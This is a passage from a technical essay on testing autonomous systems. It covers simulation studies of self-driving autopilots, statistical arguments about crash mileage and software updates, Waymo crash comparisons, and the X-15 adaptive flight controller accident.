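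*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) calculates this effect on Apollo's stopping distance. When Apollo brakes from 20 metres per second, it stops in 50.0 metres, including 20.4 metres after it has slowed to 15 metres per second. When it starts braking at 15 metres per second, it needs 31.7 metres. A tester who relied on the first result would underestimate that distance by more than 11 metres, and would wrongly expect the car to stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead.

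Apollo's rule is fixed, but a tester who records only speed and distance leaves out the braking already under way, which is part of the stored state $z$ in the notation $y = f(x, z)$ from the first section. Including it would make the result predictable again, but would add a fifth number to vary in every test.

### Eight autopilots in four traffic situations

Li and colleagues checked both assumptions on eight open autopilots. Apollo, Autoware, Carla's built-in autopilot and LGSVL are modular, with separate programs for tasks such as planning and control. InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are end-to-end systems, in which trained networks do most of the processing that turns sensor data into driving commands. The team tested each autopilot in four simulated situations: merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights.

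In the 2024 study, the team tested the modular autopilots by varying the distances of the other vehicles from 0 to 320 metres, first in steps of 40 metres and then in finer steps wherever the car switched between waiting and going. The team also removed sources of randomness, for instance by turning off Apollo's option to run several processes at once and by fixing the random settings in Carla's autopilot. Apollo and Autoware received the state of the world directly from the simulator, so misread camera images are unlikely to explain their failures.

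The percentages in the table are the share of tests in each situation with a transition failure, which is an accident or rule violation around the point where the autopilot switches from waiting to going. These failures often happen because the autopilot sets off with too little time. Some autopilots failed from certain starting positions and speeds wherever the other vehicles were, and for these the table gives the number of starting states affected. "Stuck" means the car never went ahead, although it safely could have.

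| Autopilot | Merging | Changing lanes | Crossing, yield sign | Crossing, lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | 29.4% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware | 18.0% | stuck, 4 of 4 | 61.2% | 16.7% |
| Carla | 9.0% | 17.5%; stuck, 2 of 4 | 47.5% | stuck, 2 of 4 |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | unsafe, 4 of 4 |
| InterFuser | 5.1% | 12.5% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
| MILE | 9.5% | stuck, 2 of 2 | 60.3% | 16.0% |
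| Transfuser | 6.8% | stuck, 2 of 2 | 71.5% | stuck, 2 of 2 |
| LMDrive | 2.5% | stuck, 2 of 2 | failed, 2 of 2 | failed, 2 of 2 |

LMDrive's failures at crossings included taking the wrong road, regardless of what the other vehicles did. The paper's table lists all the crossing failures as safety failures, but its text describes some of them only as route changes.

These percentages are not accident rates for ordinary driving, because the team concentrated its tests where the decision is hardest. Transition failures do not by themselves contradict rationality, because most of them are failures on hard tests, which are meant to find failures.

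### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

Irrational safety failures contradict the rationality assumption. In these failures, an autopilot passes a test but has an accident or breaks a rule in an easier one. Five of the eight autopilots failed this way. All four end-to-end systems did: InterFuser in 1.7 per cent of merging tests and 3.8 per cent of lane-change tests, Transfuser in 4.2 per cent of merging tests, LMDrive in 4.9 per cent of merging tests, and MILE in 7.3 per cent of tests at traffic lights. Apollo was the only modular system that did, in 3.9 per cent of lane-change tests.

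These rates are lower than the same autopilot's rate of transition failures in the same situation, except for LMDrive in merging. But the errors are harder to find, because testers who run only the hardest cases will miss them, and those who also run easy cases have no reason to choose one over another.

In 12.7 per cent of merging tests, Apollo also showed what Li and colleagues call irrational overcaution, waiting in an easier test after going ahead in a harder one. In the 2024 study, when Apollo approached the main road at 15 metres per second, it merged first if the other car started 65 to 85 metres away, but waited if that car started 90 to 150 metres away. Apollo stopped at the edge of the main road in both cases. The other car, which was also running an autopilot, stopped and let Apollo in when it started closer, but had time to move sideways within its lane and drive past when it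 started further away. The definition of an easier test takes the other vehicle's movements as given, but here they changed with the distance, so the inconsistency came from both cars together.

Other inconsistencies are easier to attribute to the software under test. LMDrive merged ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point, but waited when the team added a second vehicle 10 metres behind the first, which should have made no difference. Some autopilots passed a test and then failed it after the team rotated the whole arrangement on the map without changing any distance or speed.

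Comparisons like these are useful when nobody can write down the correct behaviour. They resemble metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks whether the results of related tests are consistent. Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, flew simulated drones along a route and back, and required the two flight times to match within 3 seconds. In one case the times differed by about 7 seconds. The cause appeared to be an overloaded computer, so they raised the tolerance to 10 seconds. This prevents false alarms of this kind, but it also lets through real faults that cause delays of up to 10 seconds.

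### Starting from the middle of a manoeuvre

Determinacy failed more widely. All the autopilots except LGSVL lacked it in braking, and all eight lacked it in acceleration. The differences are large at motorway speeds. Li and colleagues compared a car that had slowed from 30 to 27.5 metres per second with one that began braking at 27.5. The second car needed 26.0 metres more to stop under Apollo and 22.1 more under Autoware.

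In one acceleration test, the difference caused a crash. Carla's autopilot started 11.05 metres from an intersection at 5.0 metres per second, with another vehicle 27.6 metres away. After 2.7 metres it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second, with the other vehicle 20.75 metres away, and it went on to cross safely. When the team started a new test from exactly that midpoint state, the car accelerated more slowly and collided with the other vehicle.

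None of these failures depended on the system learning while in use. The end-to-end systems had learned from data beforehand, and the braking failures of Apollo and Autoware came from explicit formulas. At most, Apollo and Autoware briefly stored how long they had been braking, which a reset would clear. Dividing a journey into scenes can therefore give wrong predictions even when the system does not adapt.

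Although the results of a few tests did not generalise to all the others, the study still supports the use of controlled experiments. The team found the inconsistencies by changing one or two distances while holding everything else constant, and it could hardly have repeated the Carla test from the middle of the manoeuvre on a busy street.

The results apply to particular versions of open software in simulated traffic. They don't show how often commercial robotaxis have the same faults. Some of the end-to-end results rest on only two starting states. Removing randomness also made the autopilots more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

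### Designing an autopilot for its testers

Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design autopilots to be testable. To achieve determinacy, the software can calculate each step using only the current state of the car and its surroundings, then repeat the calculation from the new state. If the software starts from any point along a manoeuvre built this way, it completes the rest identically.

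Rationality would reduce the 10,000 tests at the yield sign to about 100, one for each combination of the car's distance and speed. Determinacy would reduce that to ten, all from the greatest distance. If a higher starting speed never leads to a lower speed later on or to a later arrival, those ten tests would also cover the speeds between them.

The simplest determinate rule applies full braking at once, which jolts the passengers. Designers can keep the gradual build-up if they count the current braking as part of the state, but testers then have to vary it. The team also finds it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality by design in an end-to-end system, so developers might have to give up that approach to satisfy testers.

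An autopilot can also be testable but unsafe. LGSVL was the only autopilot with determinate braking, and it had no irrational failures, but it had the highest rate of transition failures in merging and was unsafe from every starting state at traffic lights. Its testability would only let developers find these problems with fewer tests.

Rationality is also hard to establish. It lets a tester skip the easy tests, but checking for it by experiment means running them. The tester therefore has to rely on the design for assurance, as with the limit on the number of states in a finite-state machine. Sifakis proposes building autopilots around an explicit store of knowledge about roads, rules and the vehicle's own abilities, which could help testers generate scenarios and judge decisions. He describes this as a possible research direction, not a proven solution.

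Even a rational and determinate autopilot would have passed tests only on short scenes with one conflict each. The 2024 study extends the result to a whole journey by assuming that a car needs only local information and that other road users obey the traffic rules.

### When testers cannot list the parameters

The yield sign had four known parameters, but nobody can make such a list for the software that Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) consider in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. An agentic system pursues a goal through many steps, choosing its own sources and tools, keeping a memory and handing tasks to other agents. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO publications, and identified eight assumptions behind them. They argue that agentic systems weaken all eight. Their evidence is weaker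 than that for the autopilots, because they ran no tests and inferred most of the problems from descriptions of the systems and the methods.

Testers who use equivalence classes assume they can sort a system's possible actions in advance. Richard and colleagues imagine a planning system that proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both in the same class and might test only the harmless one.

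Testers also assume that they control the inputs, but a system that maintains a map of ships at sea may select which radars and reports it uses. If the tester changes the weather, the system may use different sources, and the tester can't easily tell whether the weather or the new information changed the result.

The system's boundary can also change. In a military coalition, another country may connect its planning software, which has its own rules and chain of authority, to the network after certification. The certificate then describes only the system as it was before that software was added.

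Tests of single agents are an even less reliable guide to the whole system than tests of single driving scenes. Suppose one agent plans supplies, another strikes and a third reconnaissance. Each plan may be sound on its own, but the plans may assume different timetables, and the fault appears only when another agent combines them. Engineers normally fix the format of what passes between two components in advance. Here, one agent writes ordinary language and the next interprets it, so a tester cannot list the possible messages. Testing the whole group may not give a clear answer either. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

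The remaining assumptions are that repeated runs are comparable, that old evidence stays valid until someone declares a change, that the system's objective stays fixed, and that a human supervisor can step in. Memory can make old evidence invalid even when no one has updated the system. The ship-tracking system, for example, may pass its guesses from one watch to the next along with its observations, and later act on those guesses. Its version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

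Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can still support narrower claims if the methods for doing so mature. A tester might show that an agent is acceptable for one stated role, judge each step it takes as well as its final answer, and measure how much its behaviour varies between runs.

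## What past miles say about a system that later changes

An assessor can count the crashes a fleet has in ordinary service instead of dividing driving into scenes. This is a form of complex-systems testing because it observes whole cars among real road users, without anyone having to choose the situations in advance. But the record covers only the software that was running and the streets as they were. An assessor who uses it to predict later driving needs a reason to think that neither has changed in a way that affects crashes.

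### How many miles a safety claim takes

Suppose a car has the same small chance $p$ of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. An assessor who wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below $p$ asks for enough clean miles that a car as bad as $p$ would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing them. For a confidence level $C$, this means

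$$(1-p)^n = 1 - C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

In 2016 two researchers at the American institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this formula to the US death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Here $\ln 0.05$ is about −3.00 and $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$n \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

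A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The number of miles needed without an event is roughly three divided by the event's rate per mile, so more common events need far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

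These are minimum figures, because they assume a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a fleet with a death rate 20 per cent below the human one would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing the difference.

The formula also assumes that $p$ stays constant. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), describes this assumption as "invariance in a system and the way it is used", including the car's surroundings and pattern of driving. Kalra and Paddock knew that the human benchmark was changing too, since the US traffic death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They warned that as the cars improved, verifying each change would take many millions of miles.

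### What updates do to the record

Suppose a company completes the 275 million miles without a death, with each of ten software versions driving 27.5 million of them. The newest version's miles alone support only an upper bound of 3.00 / 27.5 million, or 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles, which is ten times the original bound of 1.09. They give only 26 per cent confidence that its death rate is below the original bound.

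The company might prefer to add the versions together. If version $i$ has rate $p_i$ and drives $n_i$ miles, the chance of a clean record is approximately

$$e^{-(n_1p_1 + n_2p_2 + \dots + n_{10}p_{10})}$$

With equal shares, this depends only on the average of the ten rates, so the combined record supports the claim that the average version had fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That record is also compatible with nine perfect versions and a newest version with ten times that death rate. To rule this out, the assessor needs evidence about the update itself.

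One response is to extrapolate the trend. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to the disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software, recorded over 51 months of Waymo's tests. These models describe how failures become rarer as developers correct faults. A smooth curve through several years of updates can help a company plan its testing, but it can't show that the latest update is safe. The reason, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), is that reliability doesn't have to improve with every update, so each version needs some road testing of its own.

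A better argument for a constant accident rate applies to cars with a simple safety monitor that never changes. If the monitor catches nearly all dangerous errors, the overall rate may stay about the same while developers retrain the rest of the system. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept this as a first approximation. They add that retraining also changes which errors the monitor has to catch, and the monitor may be worse at catching the new ones.

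### Adding what assessors knew before the test

The mileage formula uses only the miles. Bayesian methods start from the assessor's confidence before the road test, called the prior, and revise it as results come in. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible accident rate, and hardly anyone can justify one in such detail. When the test produces few or no failures, the result can depend on details of the prior that the assessor made up.

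In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those consistent with that statement. In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car meets an engineering goal of $\varepsilon = 1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. This confidence might come from verifying a simple safety subsystem. The assessor wants to reach 95 per cent confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate of $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile.

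In the worst case, the 90 per cent sits exactly at the goal and the other 10 per cent just above $p$, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After $n$ clean miles, the odds that the car is acceptable are about

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\, e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$$

An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence in the goal needs 69 million miles to reach 95 per cent, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor starts with only 10 per cent confidence, the same method requires 476 million. Zhao and colleagues also calculate that, with 43 deaths on the record, the method requires about 79 billion miles to support a bound for which the classical method needs 5 billion.

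The level of detail in the records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that has made 50,000 decisions under one software version and in one kind of traffic, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log records only the total of four failures, the assessor doesn't know how many were missed hazards. The paper shows that an assessor who tries to use such coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

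### Carrying miles across an update

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to a car that has driven 69 million clean miles with version A and then receives version B. The assessor must also state the confidence $\varphi$ that B is no worse than A. The table shows how many clean miles B must drive to support the same claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

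| Confidence that the update is no worse | Clean miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The worst case contains three possibilities: both versions are good, both are bad, or A was nearly perfect and the update made B bad. Version A's clean miles make it less likely that both are bad, but they do not help rule out a bad update. An assessor who starts with a 20 per cent doubt about the update can reduce it to the permitted 5 per cent only with B's own miles. By the same formula, B would need at least about 160 million miles, however far A had driven. If the assessor starts with 99 per cent confidence in the update, the doubt is already small enough, and about 93 million clean miles with A would make miles with B unnecessary.

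B needs 170 million miles, while A needed only 69 million, because the assessor had 90 per cent confidence in A's design before A had driven any miles but has only a comparison with A as evidence for B. If engineers verify B's safety subsystem as thoroughly as they did A's, the assessor can start again from that evidence and require only 69 million miles.

The result therefore depends on $\varphi$, which can't be estimated from old mileage. A company's history of updates could provide some of the evidence, since the mileage formula also works for updates. Twenty harmless updates in a row support, with 95 per cent confidence, only the claim that fewer than 14 per cent of updates do harm. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 299 harmless updates in a row. The company must also be able to tell whether each past update did harm, which it can't do for rare accidents. And the next update must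 resemble the earlier ones, so a corrected map and a new neural network can't be counted in the same series.

The same theorem applies when a car moves to another city, where $\varphi$ is the confidence that the new streets are no more dangerous for it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that later work extended such arguments to more general claims of improvement. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cites a paper by Bev Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others about replacing a system with a "thought-to-be-better one", a description that fits most software updates.

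### Expanding a fleet in steps

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini asked a more modest question, which Salako and Muhammad summarise: how likely is a fleet to drive a limited further distance without an accident? A company can then expand in stages and use each accident-free stage to justify the next. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports their view that this "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable.

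A simplified version shows why it works. Suppose assessors are 90 per cent confident that the software will practically never cause a fatal crash, and know nothing about its rate $q$ if they are wrong. After $n$ clean miles, the chance that the next $m$ miles will also be clean is

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-q(n+m)}}{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-qn}}$$

If $q$ is high, an accident would probably have happened already. If $q$ is very low, an accident is unlikely in the next stage. The worst value lies in between, but even then the fleet has at least a 97 per cent chance of driving the same distance again without a fatal crash, and at least a 93 per cent chance of driving ten times that distance without one. The assessors never learn $q$, but they can limit how far the fleet drives before the next assessment.

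This reasoning holds only while the software and its use stay the same. If the company updates the cars between stages, the assessors again need some estimate of $\varphi$.

### What the insurers' institute found

Waymo publishes the mileage of its driverless taxis, while other operators publish few such figures or none. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used this mileage in *Rise of the machines* to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers.

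The main difficulty was counting the same kind of crash for automated and human-driven cars. At that time operators had to report even slight contact to the federal regulator, while people often don't report quite serious crashes to the police. The team reduced 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. That left 736 with usable descriptions. Three researchers read them and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 159, including the doubtful ones, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

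Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over 49.96 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles over 222 billion miles. Both figures exclude motorways. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
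|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The mix of cities explains little of the difference between Waymo's rate and the human rate. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the overall human rate to about 3.84, and Waymo's rate is still 67 per cent below that. The Austin figure is weak evidence either way because it is based on only two crashes.

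Other differences are harder to remove. The comparison area for San Francisco includes Oakland and other places where Waymo didn't drive. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, and nobody has the mileage needed to correct for this. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which reduces injuries even if the driving is no better. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. But Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for crashes that people failed to report, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

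None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but that is almost no evidence that the system is safer than human drivers. Over the same mileage, a fleet with the average human crash rate for these areas would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes, and would have none about one time in three.

The study groups its results by city and year, not by software version. Four-fifths of the miles come from 2024, so the results mostly reflect that year's software. Waymo's crash rate fell by a third, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but with only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five. Even for ordinary crashes, 49 million miles were too few to establish whether a year of updates had made the cars safer.

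### What Waymo's newer figures add

On 24 September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of data through the end of June, by which time its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo puts its rate of crashes with any reported injury at 0.67 per million miles, 82 per cent lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. Its rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was about 0.01 per million miles, 95 per cent lower than the human rate of about 0.21.

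Waymo's benchmark also comes from police reports, but its researchers adjusted it for the parts of each city where the cars drive most. They also raised the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Waymo's injury rates for its cars and for human drivers are both more than twice those in the IIHS study, but the percentage reduction is almost the same. This agreement makes it less likely that either result comes from one team's way of counting, but it is only partial confirmation because both teams relied on Waymo's mileage figures and the same federal crash reports.

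The totals are cumulative, so they respond slowly to change. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so the latest quarter added about 50 million, less than a fifth of the total. If an update had doubled the injury rate for that whole quarter, the headline reduction would have fallen only from 82 to about 79 per cent. Separate figures for each version would show such a change much sooner.

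Suppose Waymo replaced the software in all its cars once a month. Each version would drive about 17 million miles and, at the rates above, have about 11 crashes with injuries, while human drivers would have 64 over the same distance. One month would therefore be enough to show that the new version still had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A month without a serious-injury crash would just about support the same claim for serious injuries, since three divided by 0.21 is about 14 million miles.

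But it would not show that the new version was as good as the old one. If an update made serious-injury crashes five times as frequent, a month's driving would still have about a 40 per cent chance of producing none. To show that one version's death rate was no higher than the human average of 2013, the company would need to drive 275 million miles on that version without a death, which is Kalra and Paddock's figure. The fleet is now large enough to reach it, but at the current pace that would take about sixteen months without an update.

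### School buses and motorway works

Crash totals can also miss a fault if they don't cover the situation in which it occurs or that kind of error. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In 2025 the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta, and Waymo later recalled its software to correct the fault. Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars kept passing stopped buses after the company had updated the cars.

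A car that illegally passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody, so the violation usually doesn't appear in crash data. A fleet can therefore have a serious fault even while its injury rate falls. Counting encounters with buses would have revealed this fault, but better crash statistics would not have.

The mileage formula also applies to encounters. After a fix, 59 correct stops in a row would support, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the car fails at fewer than 5 per cent of stopped buses. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 299 correct stops in a row. A tester with a bus and a closed road could collect these in days, while varying the angle, the light and the traffic one at a time. The encounters must still resemble those on the street. If the car fails only when a lorry hides the bus's stop sign, 299 tests with the sign in clear view would not reveal the failure. The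 tester must also restart the count after the next update that affects this behaviour.

A change in where the cars drive can cause a similar gap. Waymo has also recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into construction zones on motorways, according to a related headline in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The driverless cars in the IIHS study had not used motorways, and Waymo's own comparison is with human driving on surface streets, so the good record came from different conditions. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, moving to motorways was like moving to a new city, and the company needed separate grounds for confidence that the cars would be as safe there.

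### Luther's case against probabilities

Ben Luther, the flight tester who called traditional testing of complex systems futile, would draw a stronger conclusion, because he holds that earlier tests are invalid for a future configuration. In *Flight Testing Tomorrow's Complex Systems*, he argues that nobody can list everything a complex system might do, so the probability of an outcome is unknowable. He concludes that engineers should not use a risk register, the usual table that rates each hazard by likelihood and severity. In his 2021 essay, he objects to people who make a subjective guess and call it a probability "when we really don't know the denominator".

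City traffic with robotaxis is complex in Luther's sense, but the denominator of the crash rate is known because Waymo counts the miles. Counting crashes also doesn't require a list of all the ways they can happen. The category "a crash with an injury" covers causes the engineers didn't foresee as well as those they did, and the frequency of such crashes can be stable even while their causes change.

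The record also allows a rough test of whether such frequencies carry over to later software. For 2021 to 2024, Teoh and colleagues found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The reduction for Waymo's whole total to June 2026 is 82 per cent, and about four-fifths of those miles came after the earlier period, while the company was updating its software and adding Atlanta. The two studies define their rates differently, so the figures match less closely than they appear to. Still, the earlier result would have predicted the later one well, which would be a remarkable coincidence if earlier evidence were invalid for new configurations.

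Luther can reply that the stability came from the operator. Waymo chose its cities, expanded gradually and kept driverless cars off motorways during the earlier period. Another company, or Waymo itself in future, might make bolder changes. The record does not guarantee that the next update will resemble the previous ones. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor to state that resemblance as an assumption, $\varphi$. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

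His argument is strongest for rare outcomes and for situations that nobody has counted. Before the cars used motorways, there was no error rate for motorway construction sites, so any number in a risk register would have been a guess. No single version has driven enough miles to estimate a rate of deaths, even though everyone knows what to count. But these limits apply to particular probabilities at a particular time, and the bus fault, for example, became measurable as soon as someone thought of counting it.

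Luther instead proposes identifying the points where engineers can control a system, testing that those controls work, and accepting that the system's performance will vary. For the school buses, the control might be a rule that holds the car whenever it detects an extended stop sign. Testers could check that rule and the detector it relies on in every new version, without knowing how often the car will meet a bus. They would still need some idea of how often each hazard occurs and how much harm it could cause to decide which controls to build and test first.

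## Robots and aircraft that adapt, and how to test the adaptation

Waymo's cars change when the company installs new software, but some machines change their own responses while they work. The usual methods of adaptation all leave something fixed, and a tester can experiment on the fixed part before the machine enters service. This counts against the second half of the claim, that reductionist tests cannot show how such a machine will behave later.

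| What changes in use | What stays fixed | What a tester can try beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The gains of a flight controller | The rule that adjusts them, and their upper and lower limits | How the rule responds to chosen flight conditions and faults |
| A robot's gait after damage | The stock of gaits and the search procedure | Recovery from chosen kinds of damage |
| A network's memory of recent events | The network's weights | Responses to chosen sequences of events |
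| A network's weights | The learning procedure | The results of learning from chosen experiences |

### Gains that adjust in flight

An aircraft's control surfaces have a strong effect in dense air at high speed and almost none at the edge of space. A damper automatically moves these surfaces to resist unwanted rotation. Its gain $K$ is the number of degrees it moves a surface for each degree per second of rotation. If $L$ is the effect of one degree of surface movement on the aircraft, the strength of the correction depends on the product $K \times L$. If the product is too small, the aircraft wallows, and if it is too large, the corrections overshoot and the aircraft oscillates. When $L$ falls to a tenth, $K$ has to rise tenfold to keep the product the same.

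The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968 and reached 354,200 feet. One of the three aircraft carried the MH-96, a controller that adjusted its own gains. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate, a sign that it was close to instability, and lowered the gain when the oscillation exceeded a preset size.

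Before the first flight, engineers connected the controller to a full-size copy of the X-15's control system and a computer that calculated the aircraft's motion. The test revealed a problem caused by the mechanical linkages, which had much more play than those in the aircraft used for earlier trials. As the simulated X-15 descended, $L$ rose quickly, but the play hid the tremble, so the gain stayed too high and the pilot's stick shook. The engineers corrected this before the aircraft flew.

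They also used the simulator to vary the aircraft's stability until nobody could fly it without the controller, and pilots still found the handling acceptable when the controller was on. In flight, the system coped with wing-tip pods, a distorted tail surface and an experimental coating that thickened one side of the tail. Both the controlled tests and the flights showed that the rule could adapt to a wide range of changes in the aircraft's aerodynamics.

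On two of the flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and the pitch correction had used all their available movement. Large signals had also reached the limits of the electronics and masked the tremble, so the controller raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft with the adaptive controller to about 261,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight. A minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wing-tip pod began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the dampers cut out at least once. The aircraft slowly yawed to the right while ground control told Adams that he was on course.

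Adams switched to manual control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air, but apparently forgot to turn off the adaptive controller. He also seems to have misread his main attitude display, which was in a mode that pilots seldom used. About a minute later he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it after three turns, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

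Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation. They also think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by turning the controller off, and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when the faults appeared. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

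The accident partly supports the claim. The danger came from a combination of electrical noise, a confusing display, a spin and a controller that responded badly to saturated signals, and no test of the controller alone would have shown the whole combination. But the investigators also blame the lack of a component test. Managers had not required environmental testing of experimental equipment, and the device that arced was operating on a high-altitude flight for the first time. A few hours in a vacuum chamber might have revealed the fault. Engineers already knew that the controller tended to oscillate near its maximum gain.

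The controller's 64 earlier flights without a fatal crash were weak evidence that it was safe. By the formula used for road miles, they support only the claim that fewer than about 4.6 per cent of flights would end in a fatal crash.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident 40 years later. They modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, and the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading and spun. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft recovered. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller.

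The simulation shows that the new controller can handle one plausible version of the fault, which is useful but much narrower than the conclusion drawn from it. The controller's designers had allowed for exactly the kind of change simulated, a loss of effectiveness in actuators with known limits. The real disturbance also put noise into the electronics and left the pilot with unreliable instruments.

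### A proof that left out the fast dynamics

By about 1980, control theorists had proved that several newer kinds of adaptive controller were stable. In these designs, a reference model specifies how the aircraft or other machine should respond, and the controller adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference between that response and the actual one. The proofs assumed the designer knew certain facts about the structure of the machine's dynamics, but real machines always have some fast behaviour that the designer's model omits, such as the bending of a wing.

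Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. They simulated a simple machine with a small amount of extra fast dynamics:

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

Here $s$ is the variable engineers use to describe how a system responds at different frequencies. The first fraction describes the machine as the designer understood it, and the second describes the part the designer left out. When the command signal included an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second, the system became unstable within 20 seconds. At that frequency the machine responds half a cycle late, so corrections push in the wrong direction. A slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second produced no instability.

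A second kind of failure is harder to detect. The controller changes each parameter at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by another measured signal. Suppose that both contain an oscillation of the same frequency, with sizes $a$ and $c$ and a phase difference $\varphi$. Their product has a constant part, so the parameter drifts:

$$k(t) \approx k_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,c\,t\cos\varphi$$

Rohrs and colleagues gave the controller a constant command and added a small oscillation to the output at 8 radians per second, a frequency that appeared harmless. The output seemed to settle, but one parameter kept drifting for several minutes until the system became unstable. They found the same drift at every frequency they tried.

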